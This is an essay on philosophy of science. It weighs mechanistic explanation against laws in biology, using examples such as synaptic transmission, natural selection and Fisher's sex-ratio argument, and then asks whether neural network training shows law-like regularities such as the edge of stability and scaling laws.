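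The difference matters most when a generalization describes a behaviour without showing what happens inside. A physicist can deduce from the gas law and a rise in temperature that a balloon will expand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the law describes this expansion but does not explain it. The balloon expands because the molecules in a hotter gas move faster and strike it with greater force. Mechanists can still accept that heating explains why a particular balloon expanded, since it was the cause. They distinguish what caused a change from how the thing that changed works.

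Unlike a deduction, which either succeeds or fails, a description of a mechanism can be more or less complete. For example, neuroscientists could explain a good deal about synaptic transmission before anyone had identified the SNARE proteins. Machamer and colleagues think that universal laws in the traditional sense have few if any applications in neurobiology or molecular biology, and that a mechanism's activities make its regularities more than accidental.

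In "Thinking about Mechanisms" (2000), Machamer, Darden and Craver discussed only neurobiology and molecular biology, and left open whether their account also applies to thinking or to societies. They did not claim that all scientists look for mechanisms or that every explanation describes one, and they admitted that they had only sketched many of their arguments. Their conclusion was bolder: nobody can understand those two fields without thinking about mechanisms. This is hard to dispute for chemical transmission. They made no such claim about population genetics, where the formula for the decline of a harmful allele contains frequencies and fitnesses but does not describe any working parts.

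## Whether mechanisms need laws, and what they leave unexplained

Neuroscientists use Ohm's law, which relates voltage to current, to describe part of how neurons signal to one another. No comparable law describes how proteins bind to DNA, yet biologists use this binding to explain a great deal. Machamer and colleagues take this to show that a mechanism need not involve laws. If someone changed one base in a stretch of DNA, and the cell then made the protein as usual, the new protein might bind more tightly than the old one. On their view, this counterfactual is true because of what the parts of the cell do. They conclude that "no philosophical work is done" by positing a law behind these activities.

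### Laws behind activities

Glennan's 1996 definition of a mechanism, by contrast, relies on direct causal laws. He held that a lower-level mechanism explains each of these laws, and that this series of explanations ends with the fundamental laws of physics. Machamer and colleagues objected that biologists can rarely state a direct causal law for the activities they describe. Glennan's later definition avoids this objection but still defines mechanisms partly by generalizations.

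Leuridan (2010), in *Can Mechanisms Really Replace Laws of Nature?*, argues that every mechanism of the kind biologists study depends on regularities. He uses "law" in Mitchell's broad sense, for any generalization stable and strong enough to help people predict, explain or control something. Such a law can be very weak. In the London cholera epidemic of 1854, John Snow counted 71 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by a company whose water was polluted with sewage, and 5 per 10,000 houses supplied by a rival with clean water. Most households with polluted water had no deaths, but the difference between the two death rates was large enough to act on.

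Leuridan argues that biologists would not call something a mechanism unless it behaved fairly stably as a whole, and that it could hardly do so unless its parts were also fairly regular. If each part of a synapse acted at random, regardless of what the other parts were doing and what it had done before, the synapse would be very unlikely to pass on signals in any stable way. So a description of the synapse has to include generalizations about channels, calcium and vesicles. Leuridan thinks mechanisms depend on regularities but not the reverse. Some regularities may be fundamental, with no mechanism beneath them, and a randomized trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows how.

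Craver and Kaiser (2013), in *Mechanisms and Laws*, reply that the first part is true by definition, because Leuridan considers only mechanisms with stable behaviour. The second part shows only that randomly behaving components are unlikely to produce a regularity, not that they can't. Craver and Kaiser also deny that a model of a mechanism must contain general statements. A textbook diagram may show a single representative synapse, and how many real synapses it fits is a separate question. But they agree that biologists need generalizations to find mechanisms and test ideas about them, and they consider the conflict between mechanisms and Mitchell's kind of law artificial.

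In *Mechanisms, Laws, and Regularities*, Andersen says that Leuridan treats regularities and laws as the same thing. Andersen holds that regularities are "what laws describe and what mechanisms explain". Biologists knew the patterns of inheritance before they knew what chromosomes did, and the patterns gave them a reason to look for the mechanism. That mechanism includes further regularities, such as the way cells copy DNA, but these have mechanisms of their own. Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten, in *Mechanisms, laws and explanation*, likewise say that mechanisms explain the regular release of neurotransmitter and the elliptical orbits of the planets.

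The orbits show that describing an activity is sometimes not enough. Gravitational attraction is an activity, but the fact that the sun attracts the planets does not explain why their orbits are ellipses. If the attraction weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square, the planets would not keep to elliptical orbits. The explanation therefore needs a generalization about how strong the attraction is at each distance. Neuroscientists need one too. The current through an open channel is roughly

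I = g(V − E),

where g is the channel's conductance, V is the voltage across the membrane, and E is the voltage at which the current would stop. A channel with a conductance of 20 picosiemens, at a voltage 100 millivolts from E, carries 2 picoamperes. Without such a formula, nobody could calculate whether a given number of open channels will make the next neuron fire.

Machamer and colleagues can accept this. They deny that activities happen because of a law that exists in addition to them, whereas the formula only describes how strong an activity is under various conditions. So their claim about what exists is compatible with Leuridan's claim that scientists need generalizations to describe it.

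### Mechanisms that rarely work

The main example that Machamer and colleagues chose may fail their own requirement that a mechanism work regularly. In *Regularities and Causality; Generalizations and Causal Explanations*, Bogen (2005) challenges the idea that causation requires regularity, using neurotransmitter release as one of his cases. A signal reaching the end of a neuron fails to cause release more often than it succeeds, and nobody has found differences in the background conditions that account for the failures. Bogen points out that the nervous system can still function because it has so many places where release can occur. For instance, if each place has a 10% chance of release, the chance that at least one of 20 independent places will release is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

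Bogen convinced Machamer, who by 2004 wanted to drop "regular" from the definition of a mechanism. Craver and Kaiser agree with them. They compare the neuron to a rusty chainsaw that hardly ever starts, and argue that what matters is how a mechanism works when it does work. Leuridan answers that a steady 10% chance of working is itself a regularity, since regularities need not be strict. Craver and Kaiser object that by that standard a mechanism that worked once in a million attempts would also be regular, so the requirement would exclude almost nothing.

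They also argue that one event can cause another without any regularity. In a world containing only two billiard balls that collide only once and fly apart, whether the balls affected each other seems to depend only on that collision.

Another of their cases involves three neurons. Neurons A and B each have a 0.5 chance of making neuron C fire, and C never fires by itself. On one occasion all three fire. A alone, B alone, or both may have caused C to fire. If A and B act independently, each of these possibilities had a probability of 0.25 beforehand, so they are equally likely once we know that C fired. The generalizations about A and B do not determine which possibility is true, so something about that particular occasion must.

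These cases make it hard to insist that a mechanism must have worked many times. But they don't show how scientists could discover one that worked only once and whose parts followed no known regularities, and Craver and Kaiser admit that we might never know about such a mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Beate Krickel suggests a weaker requirement, that when the phenomenon occurs, the mechanism has typically been at work. The chainsaw meets this requirement because its engine is running whenever the chain moves, even though the engine seldom starts. A mechanism can therefore fail often, and a scientist who observes the phenomenon still knows which mechanism to look for.

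### Four descriptions of one neuron

Even if mechanisms need no laws, mechanists still have to say what makes a description of one a good explanation. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that they have said little beyond the uncontroversial point that some explanations show how things work. She compares four models of a neuron that releases neurotransmitter after other neurons have exposed it to some:

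| Model | How it connects exposure to release | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Channels open, the signal travels along the neuron, calcium enters and vesicles release their contents | None |
| Vibration | The membrane vibrates when neurotransmitter binds, and calcium enters afterwards | The vibration is a side effect and does not cause what follows |
| Quarter-neurons | A change in one quarter of the neuron changes the next quarter, and so on to the end | The divisions are arbitrary |
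| Atoms | Each atom moves and interacts according to physical laws | The detail is far too fine |

Every model in the table describes organized parts that change over time and connects the right input to the right output, and none is false. The definitions of a mechanism therefore do not exclude the three bad models, so mechanists need standards for choosing the right causes, parts and level of detail.

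Some mechanists use Woodward's account of causation to exclude the vibration, because the neuron would still release its neurotransmitter if someone could stop the membrane from vibrating. Franklin-Hall finds this reasonable, but thinks that mechanists who borrow an account of causation add little themselves. Bogen and Machamer rely on activities instead, but they deny that any general account can distinguish activities from mere correlations, and they leave it to scientists to identify the activities. So they can object to the vibration model only by pointing out that competent scientists do not treat the vibration as a cause of release.

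The quarter-neurons are harder to exclude. Craver requires that a real part have a stable cluster of properties, exist under normal conditions, be detectable with several kinds of device, and be usable for changing other things. A quarter of a neuron passes all of these tests. Researchers can record from it, and they can stimulate it to affect the rest of the cell. Franklin-Hall tries to help with a stricter test, which requires a part's relevant properties to remain stable in all the conditions in which the whole neuron works. A quarter-neuron passes this test too, because it can transmit the signal whenever the whole neuron can.

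The best reply, I think one can say on the mechanists' behalf, begins with the interventions that each model covers.

A drug that blocks calcium channels prevents neurotransmitter release at the end of the neuron without stopping the signal from travelling along it. The standard model implies this, but the quarter-neuron model does not, because it groups the calcium channels with everything else in the last quarter. So biologists have a reason other than habit to divide the neuron into channels and vesicles.

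By this measure, however, the model made of atoms would be better still, since it covers more interventions. A mechanist has to add that an explanation should omit details that make no difference to what it explains. The exact position of most atoms makes no difference to whether the neuron releases its neurotransmitter. This standard for the level of detail comes from Woodward's idea of making a difference, not from the definition of a mechanism. Machamer and colleagues observed that each field stops at the activities its researchers find unproblematic, but they did not thereby give a standard for where researchers should stop. Franklin-Hall's criticism is best read as showing that the mechanists' account is incomplete, since she does not accuse them of believing anything false.

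### Whether natural selection is a mechanism

Natural selection fits the definition of a mechanism less easily than a neuron does. Biologists often call it a mechanism, though Havstad (2011) notes in *Problems for Natural Selection as a Mechanism* that Darwin never did so in the first edition of the *Origin*. Skipper and Millstein (2004) argue in *Thinking About Evolutionary Mechanisms* that neither Glennan's definition nor that of Machamer and colleagues captures natural selection, although they think mechanists could develop one that does.

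Their objections concern organization and productive continuity as well as regularity. Unlike the parts of a synapse, the members of a population have no fixed arrangement, and it is hard to name one activity by which each stage of selection produces the next.

The law professor Benjamin Barros replied in 2008 that natural selection is a probabilistic mechanism with two levels. His example is a population of shore snails, some with high-spired shells and others with low-spired ones. At the level of individuals, a crab that attacks a snail is more likely to succeed if the shell has a high spire. At the level of the population, these attacks gradually make low-spired shells more common. Barros then generalizes the account by replacing the crabs with any source of selection pressure and the shells with any two forms of a trait.

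Havstad objects that the general version is no longer specific to natural selection. It applies equally to someone picking the black marbles out of a bowl, or to a sieve that retains large particles. She contrasts it with the mechanism of gene expression, which always involves DNA, RNA and protein, molecules that biologists can identify by their chemistry. Selection is more like respiration, which mammals carry out with lungs, fish with gills and insects through openings called spiracles. Nobody describes a general mechanism of respiration whose parts are "the respirator" and "the respired".

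Barros could exclude the marbles by requiring the survivors to reproduce and their offspring to resemble them. But that would not answer the comparison with respiration, because the general account would still identify its parts only by their roles. The account of the snails, however, describes what particular animals do. So it seems reasonable to say that particular cases of selection involve mechanisms, while the general theory describes what very different cases have in common.

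Glennan and Millstein disagree about whether a population can itself be a cause. Glennan imagines light and dark water bugs in a pond. The fish that eat them learn to look for the more common colour, so bugs of the rarer colour survive better. He argues that a colour's frequency is relevant to survival, but that only individual fish and bugs produce anything, when the fish eat bugs and the bugs reproduce. Millstein replies in *Natural Selection and Causal Productivity* that populations can act as wholes, for example when water bugs migrate together. But she agrees that selection is not a mechanism in Glennan's sense, because explaining a population's change by what the whole population does is different from explaining it by the interaction of its parts.

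### Fisher's sex-ratio argument

In his book of 1930, Fisher used the same kind of dependence on frequency to explain why so many species have about as many males as females. Suppose that a population of 40 males and 60 females produces 100 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average

100 / 40 = 2.5

offspring each, and the females average

100 / 60 ≈ 1.67.

A parent whose ten children were all sons could therefore expect 25 grandchildren, while one with ten daughters could expect about 17. If parents differ in their tendency to have sons, and their offspring inherit the tendency, selection will make sons more common. The advantage of having sons shrinks as the number of males rises, and if males came to outnumber females, parents would get more grandchildren from daughters. With 50 of each, males and females both average two offspring, and a parent of ten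 can expect 20 grandchildren whatever the mixture of sons and daughters.

Fisher stated the result in terms of the resources, such as food and time, that parents put into raising their young. Selection favours putting equal total resources into sons and daughters. If raising a son takes twice the resources of raising a daughter, the population should settle at two daughters for every son. Each son will then have twice as many offspring as a daughter, which makes up for the extra resources.

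The argument does not depend on how organisms determine sex. In mammals, sex depends on whether the sperm carries an X or a Y chromosome. A female wasp can usually determine the sex of her young by fertilizing an egg or leaving it unfertilized, and in many turtles sex depends on the temperature of the nest. The argument also does not specify which path a population took to an even ratio. Sober pointed out in 1983 that this is an advantage, because the explanation shows that the population would have reached the same result from many different starting points. Deulofeu similarly thinks that population genetics can explain how traits change in a population without detailed causal information about its individual members.

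A mechanist can reply that equal segregation of the X and Y chromosomes already explains why about half of all newborn mammals are male. It does, but it leaves open why selection has not favoured a mechanism that produces more of one sex, which Fisher's argument explains.

The argument still depends on causes. It assumes, for instance, that males compete for mates throughout the population. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1967 that when brothers instead compete with one another to mate with their own sisters, as in many fig wasps, a mother gains little from having more than a few sons and produces mostly daughters. Removing males from Fisher's population would also change the outcome, by increasing the advantage of having sons. The explanation is therefore causal by Woodward's standard, even though it describes no mechanism.

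### Explanations that leave out the details

Neuroscience also has explanations that succeeded before anyone knew the mechanism. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical signal that travels along a neuron. In their model, the membrane's conductance for potassium is proportional to n⁴, where n is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on voltage and time. They pictured n as the chance that a charged particle was in the right position, with four such particles needed to let potassium through. But they warned that the success of the equations was no evidence for this picture.

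Weber (2006) argues in *Causes without Mechanisms* that the Hodgkin-Huxley model was explanatory, even though some of its assumptions about the mechanism were false, because it contained invariant generalizations. Craver has denied that the model's equations explained why the conductances change, since explaining that required knowledge of the channels. These claims are compatible because the equations show how the signal depends on the conductances, while the channels explain why the conductances depend on voltage.

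Other philosophers think that some explanations rest on mathematical structure, so learning more about the mechanism would add nothing to them. Philippe Huneman argued in 2010 that a topological explanation derives a system's behaviour from the pattern of connections within it. Suppose nine species in a food web are each linked only to a tenth. If one of the ten dies out at random, there is a 90% chance that the other nine will remain connected, but if the tenth species is the one that dies out, no links remain. Both results follow from the pattern of links, whatever the species are.

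Craver replied in 2016 that such a pattern of links explains only when the links represent the right relations in the world. If two species are linked only because they are common in the same years, losing one may have no effect on the other. The mathematics would be the same, but it would not explain why the community survived. So a topological explanation still requires knowing what the links represent, even if it can ignore how each species catches its food.

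Robert Batterman and Collin Rice made a different argument in 2014. Physicists can simulate a fluid with imaginary particles that hop between points on a grid and bounce off one another. Real molecules don't move this way, but averaging over many particles gives the same flow pattern as a real fluid in a pipe. Batterman and Rice argue that the explanation comes from a mathematical demonstration that molecular details make no difference on a large scale, so many different fluids behave alike. They deny that the simulation explains the pattern by accurately representing a mechanism. They think Fisher's argument likewise applies to many species because the differences between them are irrelevant to the result.

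Lange objected in 2015 that this may turn out to be an explanation by common features after all. For instance, the imaginary particles and real molecules both conserve momentum when they collide, and a simulation without this feature would not give the right flow. A mechanist can add that showing which details are irrelevant also shows which features of a mechanism matter. That is a good reply to the claim that the model has nothing in common with the fluid. But the demonstration still doesn't describe a mechanism, because even a complete description of one fluid would not show why so many others flow in the same way.

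### How mechanisms and generalizations work together

Biologists who study one species often want to know whether the result holds for others. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan worked mainly on fruit flies but wanted to understand inheritance in general, and Leuridan takes this as evidence that biologists look for stable regularities. Craver and Kaiser reply that calling a regularity stable only asserts that it holds elsewhere, without explaining why or helping anyone find out where it stops holding. They recommend the philosopher Daniel Steel's method of comparing the mechanisms in two species at the stages where they are most likely to differ.

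Meiotic drive shows why the choice of stage matters. In some fruit flies, the paired chromosomes separate normally, but an allele on one of them disables sperm that carry the other chromosome. A biologist who compared only the separation of the chromosomes would wrongly expect Mendel's even split. Comparing the sperm that survive would reveal the difference. Steel notes that a later stage can be more informative than an earlier one because it may also show the effects of earlier differences.

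Biologists can therefore explain inheritance without the exceptionless laws of the covering-law model, but they still need Mendel's rule. Without counting offspring, they would not have known that an allele had reached 90% of them instead of half, and would have had no reason to look for an allele that disables sperm. Once they know the mechanism, they can predict which flies will depart from the rule and keep using one half for the rest.

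## Regularities in neural networks trained by gradient descent

Engineers specify the process that trains a neural network before they run it, whereas biologists had to infer how evolution works from fossils, breeding experiments and experiments on bacteria. Beatty argued that biology lacks laws because of how organisms evolved. Neural networks are produced by a different process, so they might have laws that organisms lack.

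### Gradient descent and natural selection

Evolution and gradient descent both build complicated things through many small changes, without anyone designing the parts. But selection can only sort mutations that arose without regard to benefit, whereas each step of gradient descent is taken in a direction that locally reduces the loss. Training therefore doesn't have to wait for a lucky change like the one that let some of Lenski's bacteria eat citrate. Beatty traced strong contingency mainly to the order in which useful mutations happen to arise, which has no direct counterpart in training.

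Chance still affects training through the random seed, partly because engineers usually estimate the best direction for each step from a small random batch of examples. Researchers call this stochastic gradient descent.

Training changes a single network rather than a population, so there are no allele frequencies, and the Hardy–Weinberg law and Fisher's theorem do not apply.

Neural networks may differ most from organisms in what researchers can know about them. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that the "equations of motion" of training are open to view, and that researchers can record every parameter and gradient. An engineer who fixes the seed, the data and the order of the arithmetic gets an identical network each time. Lenski could restart a population from a frozen sample, but he could not make the same mutations recur.

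A network's history matters even when the rule of change is known. The language-model researcher Naomi Saphra told Quanta Magazine (2025) that "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent", adapting the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's remark about biology and evolution. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she had already criticized researchers who study only the finished network. A pattern they find there may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training that has no function. It may also have mattered only because later features could not form without it. Language models, for instance, first predict words from short runs of neighbouring words and learn more of the grammar later.

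Saphra's own example is a case of strong contingency. She and her co-authors trained text classifiers repeatedly on the same task and data with different random seeds, and the results fell into distinct clusters that handled new kinds of text differently. The differences were lasting, not just early and late stages of one path on which the slower runs would eventually catch up. Versions saved during training showed that some networks crossed to the better cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it.

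She sensibly limits the comparison, noting that stochastic gradient descent is not literally evolution, that watching a network train cannot replace experiments on it, and that some claims about a finished network can be supported without studying its training history.

### Beatty's thesis restated for networks

Beatty wrote only about organisms, but his thesis could be extended to trained networks. Some generalizations about these networks would then belong to mathematics, or follow from mathematics together with a description of the network, the data and the training rule. All others would describe contingent outcomes of training and of engineers' choices.

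Taken literally, the first part would cover everything, because a training run is a calculation and every fact about the finished network follows from the code, the data and the seed. Beatty faced the same difficulty with physics and the early Earth, and his answer works here too. We should ask whether mathematics alone explains why a generalization holds so widely, or whether we also have to mention what people trained their networks on and how.

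Both kinds of contingency apply to neural networks. A rule is weakly contingent if it would stop holding when engineers changed their methods, and strongly contingent if a different random seed could have produced a different rule. Fashion is another source of contingency, one that organisms lack. If nearly every laboratory uses the same design and training method, a regularity can look universal only because nobody has tried anything else. A regularity may therefore be a theorem, a generalization that is stable across many designs and kinds of data, or an accident of current practice. The verdicts below come from applying Beatty's standard, not from the researchers who measured the regularities.

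Some regularities are clearly theorems. Take a tiny network that multiplies its input by a parameter a and then by a second parameter b. Its output depends only on the product ab, and so does its loss. Let g be the rate at which the loss changes with that product. If the steps are infinitely small, a changes at the rate −gb and b at the rate −ga, so a² − b² changes at the rate

2a(−gb) − 2b(−ga) = 0.

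Training can change the weights a and b a great deal, but if the steps are infinitely small, a² − b² stays the same whatever the data. Simon and colleagues describe similar conserved quantities in much larger networks and trace them to symmetries, as physicists do with conservation laws. In this case, doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. A step of finite size s multiplies a² − b² by 1 − s²g², where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to ab, so in practice the quantity is only nearly constant. Like Fisher's theorem, the result is general and supports counterfactuals, but it can be proved without running any experiments.

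### The edge of stability

A better candidate for an empirical law concerns curvature, which is how fast the slope of the loss changes as a parameter moves. Suppose that the loss is ½cx², where c is the curvature and x is the error, the distance of a parameter from its best value. The slope is cx, so a step of size s changes the error to

x − scx = (1 − sc)x.

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − sc. With s = 0.01, the outcome depends on the curvature like this:

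| Curvature c | Multiplier 1 − sc | What happens to the error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | It shrinks steadily |
| 150 | −0.5 | It changes sign at every step but shrinks |
| 200 | −1 | It jumps back and forth without shrinking |
| 210 | −1.1 | It changes sign and grows, about 117-fold in 50 steps |

The error grows when c exceeds 2/s, because 1 − sc is then below −1. A real network has a different curvature in each direction, and researchers call the largest its sharpness. One would therefore expect training to succeed only if the sharpness stayed safely below 2/s.

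In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) used full-batch training, which computes every step from all the examples. The sharpness rose to about 2/s, where s is the step size, then stayed at or just above that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling in the long run. They saw this in eleven network designs trained on small photographs with two different measures of error, and in a language model.

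The result holds under intervention. When the step size was reduced from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through one run, the sharpness climbed again until it reached the new threshold of 300. A standard version of momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, raises the threshold to (2 + 2β)/s, where β is the fraction carried over. With momentum added, the sharpness levelled off at this higher value. By Woodward's standard, the step size therefore helps to explain where the sharpness settles.

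Two processes produce this behaviour, and researchers understand only one of them well. According to Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, the sharpness stays near 2/s because of a feedback that the simple quadratic loss leaves out. In a real network, the sharpness S itself varies from place to place. When the parameters swing back and forth with size x along the sharpest direction, the gradient acquires an extra term,

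½x²∇S,

where ∇S points towards greater sharpness. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so each step also reduces the sharpness a little, and larger swings reduce it more. Once it falls below 2/s the swings die down, and it can rise again. Averaging over the swings gave equations that accurately predicted the long-term path of many networks. The exact path is much harder to predict, since it is very sensitive to where it starts and often chaotic when several directions reach the threshold together. As with Lenski's populations, the coarse description is more repeatable than the details.

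In the averaged equations, the sharpness stays at exactly 2/s. But *Edge Flow* (2026) reports that the sharpness settles somewhat higher once several directions have reached the threshold, and offers a model that partly reproduces the difference.

Nobody has a general explanation of why the sharpness rises. Mathematicians have proved that it does in some simple cases. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that it climbs past 2/s in a very small classifier with suitable starting values. But *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) describes a solvable model in which training ends at the same sharpness whatever the starting parameters, so the sharpness rises if they are small and falls if they are large. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained image classifiers with ten optimizers (variants of the rule for updating parameters).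 At very small step sizes, the sharpness ended below its starting value. At somewhat larger step sizes it rose, and did so in nearly the same way for every optimizer but differently for each network design. The rise seems to come from the network and its task, while the optimizer determines where it stops.

Cohen and colleagues already listed other exceptions in 2021. Sharpness rises less in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With one common measure of error, it drops at the end of training. With small random batches, it may not settle at a fixed value. This last exception matters because hardly anyone trains large networks on full batches.

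Recent work on language models partly fills that gap. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) tracked a stand-in for sharpness in OLMo-2 7B, a model with seven billion parameters. This measure fell quickly at first, then rose through the rest of pre-training and the stage after it. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined over 3,000 saved versions from more than 100 training runs, with models of up to 787 million parameters. They replaced the 2/s rule with a broader test that allows for random batches and modern optimizers. It checks whether a slightly larger step would make a quadratic approximation of the loss diverge while real training continued. The edge of stability was common, but it disappeared when batches were too small and after engineers had cut the step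 size far enough, as they normally do towards the end of a run.

The 2/s threshold is a theorem, but the tendency of sharpness to rise is an empirical generalization that is fairly stable across designs and tasks and has known exceptions. Whether a given network trains at the edge depends on the step and batch sizes that engineers choose. For one standard image classifier, Cohen and colleagues calculated that training with steps small enough to stay below the threshold would take at least 16,622 updates, whereas training with a larger step size took 329. Networks therefore typically train at the edge of stability partly because engineers want to save time. As with the Hardy–Weinberg law, the mathematics is sound but depends on a premise that the mathematics does not guarantee.

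### Scaling laws

The regularities with the greatest practical influence are scaling laws, which relate a network's loss to the amount of data, the number of parameters or the amount of computation. For a language model, the loss measures how poorly it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. As the amount of data D grows, the loss falls roughly as

L(D) = L₀ + A/D^α,

where L₀ is the loss that no amount of data would remove, A is a constant and α is the exponent. Multiplying the data by ten multiplies the excess loss, the part above L₀, by 10^(−α). If α is 0.185, about 65% of the excess remains. Halving it takes about 42 times as much data.

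That exponent comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, who predicted it from two properties of a text. The first is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which they write as n^(−β). The second is how quickly the uncertainty about the next token falls towards its minimum as a reader takes more earlier tokens into account, written n^(−γ). The argument has three steps:

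1. In a sample of P tokens, random noise in the measured links is about P^(−1/2). A model can learn a link only if it stands out from this noise, so n^(−β) must be at least about P^(−1/2).
2. The greatest usable distance therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)).
3. If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the excess loss is the uncertainty that remains there, which falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

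So α = γ/(2β). For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, the measured values were γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives α = 0.185. For Wikipedia articles they were 0.265 and 0.94, which gives 0.141. Networks trained on these texts improved at rates consistent with both predictions, within error margins of 0.013 and 0.025.

This result is impressive because the formula has no parameter to adjust after the networks have been trained. But Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate γ with trained language models, because counting every long sequence of tokens is impossible. Several model designs gave consistent values. Their tests reached distances of only a few tens of tokens. They also expect the third step to fail for shallow networks, which could not learn quickly enough within the usable distance.

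Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue almost the opposite view, that current language models all share an exponent of 1/3 for data and for model size, and that the kind of text changes only the constants such as A. They trace the exponent for data to softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. As the predictions approach the right answers, softmax makes the gradients shrink, which slows learning to this rate. If computation is proportional to data times model size, and each grows as the square root of computation, the excess loss should fall with computation to the power −1/6. Ten times the computation would then reduce the excess loss to 68% of its earlier value.

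The existing measurements do not settle the matter. DeepMind's Chinchilla models are a standard test case, and Liu and Gore note that the original analysis put their exponent for data at 0.28 while a later one put it at 0.37. Both are close to 1/3, but they have noticeably different consequences:

| Source of the exponent for data | α | Excess loss left after ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Cagnetta and colleagues, Wikipedia | 0.141 | 72% |
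| Cagnetta and colleagues, TinyStories | 0.185 | 65% |
| Chinchilla, original analysis | 0.28 | 52% |
| Liu and Gore, predicted for all texts | 0.333 | 46% |
| Chinchilla, later analysis | 0.37 | 43% |

The two theories may apply to different situations. Cagnetta and colleagues studied networks whose performance was limited only by the amount of training text. Liu and Gore consider a single pass through a very large text, where more data also means more training steps. Even so, the low exponents for Wikipedia and TinyStories make it hard to believe that an exponent of 1/3 holds for language models in general.

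Other work also links the exponent to the data. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) predicts it from how common rare items are, and its five predictions were all slightly too low, by about 0.015 on average. The calculation requires a known distribution, and the distribution for natural text is not known. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the exponent can also depend on how people prepare the data and whether the network develops new internal features during training. Simon and colleagues, who cite Cagnetta's work as progress, conclude that no theory can yet predict exponents reliably across realistic cases.

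The power-law form is much more robust than the value of any exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trained networks to predict random walks, in which a point moves at random between connected nodes, and also found power laws. When the amount of data varied, the mean squared error of power-law fits was 50 to 100 times lower than that of exponential fits. The form therefore doesn't depend on anything peculiar to human language.

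I therefore class the power-law form as a stable generalization and each exponent as contingent. If the formula of Cagnetta and colleagues is right, the exponent follows mathematically from β and γ, but their values depend on how people happen to write. Biologists similarly find that metabolic rate follows a power of body mass, with an exponent that differs between groups.

Some regularities in the same models are contingent on engineering practice. Liu and Gore calculate that the best Chinchilla-style model would be about 64 times as wide as it is deep, where width is the number of values that represent each token and depth is the number of layers. Several well-known families of models have proportions close to this, but any ratio from about 20 to 180 would raise the excess loss by less than 5%. This is a case of functional equivalence, since engineers could adopt quite different proportions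 with little increase in loss.

### Learning mechanics

In April 2026 Simon and colleagues proposed combining such results into a science that they call learning mechanics. It would describe training mathematically, as mechanics describes motion, with parameters in place of positions and gradients in place of forces. They offer five lines of evidence that the science is already taking shape:

- Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. One kind, the deep linear network, tends to learn the strongest patterns in its data first and the weaker ones later.
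- Networks become simpler to analyse as their size approaches infinity, just as the gas law is easiest to derive for infinitely many molecules. Depending on how engineers scale the output of a very wide network, its internal features either stay almost fixed or change substantially during training.
- Simple empirical laws describe some large-scale quantities, such as the loss and the sharpness.
- Theory can separate the effects of the settings that engineers choose before training. With one way of scaling these settings, they can find a good step size on a narrow network and reuse it on a much wider one.
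- Some behaviour recurs across different designs, data and tasks, including similarities in what networks represent internally.

The fourth line includes a rule for adjusting step size to batch size, which shows how far these regularities depend on the training method. With stochastic gradient descent, an engineer who uses batches four times as large can make the steps four times as large and expect almost the same path for the same number of examples. Most language models use adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step for each parameter, and for these the theory recommends steps only twice as large. Each rule is stable within its method but does not apply to neural networks in general.

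Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability to be its biology. Interpretability researchers look inside trained networks for the parts that produce particular behaviour. Their results are mostly qualitative, whereas learning mechanics would predict quantities but explain little about what a part of a network means. Research at a third level, similar to psychology, would cover a model's abilities, personality and goals.

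Learning mechanics resembles physics in style, but its subject is closer to that of population genetics. Physics constrains organisms but does not explain how they came to have their parts, whereas learning mechanics is a theory of how networks come to be as they are. Simon and colleagues hope that it will do for interpretability what evolution does for biology. They also want to derive their laws from a first-principles description of training. If they succeed, Beatty could classify the derived laws as mathematics, just as he could Fisher's theorem. Researchers would still have to find out empirically which real networks and data meet the theorems' conditions.

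Simon and colleagues answer five objections. One is that capable people have looked for a theory for decades without finding it. Simon and colleagues reply that successful deep learning is recent, that it has given theorists many new phenomena to measure, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. Another objection is that theorists understand only networks far simpler than a modern language model. They accept this but point out that partial theories already help engineers choose step sizes and divide a budget between data and parameters. A third is that equations for parameters are too detailed to show what matters about a model's behaviour. They answer that research is needed at all three levels.

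Some people expect AI systems to work out the theory before human researchers do. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that humans and AI will make the breakthroughs together, and add that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can understand. Their second point is stronger, because the first is only a forecast.

The remaining objection is that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of learning. Proponents of learning mechanics answer that the field needs both, and that learning mechanics should include them. Work on scaling laws supports this answer, but it also supports much of the objection. The same kind of network improves faster on TinyStories than on Wikipedia, and the equations of gradient descent cannot predict that difference without measurements of the texts.

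## Whether separately trained networks develop the same internal structure

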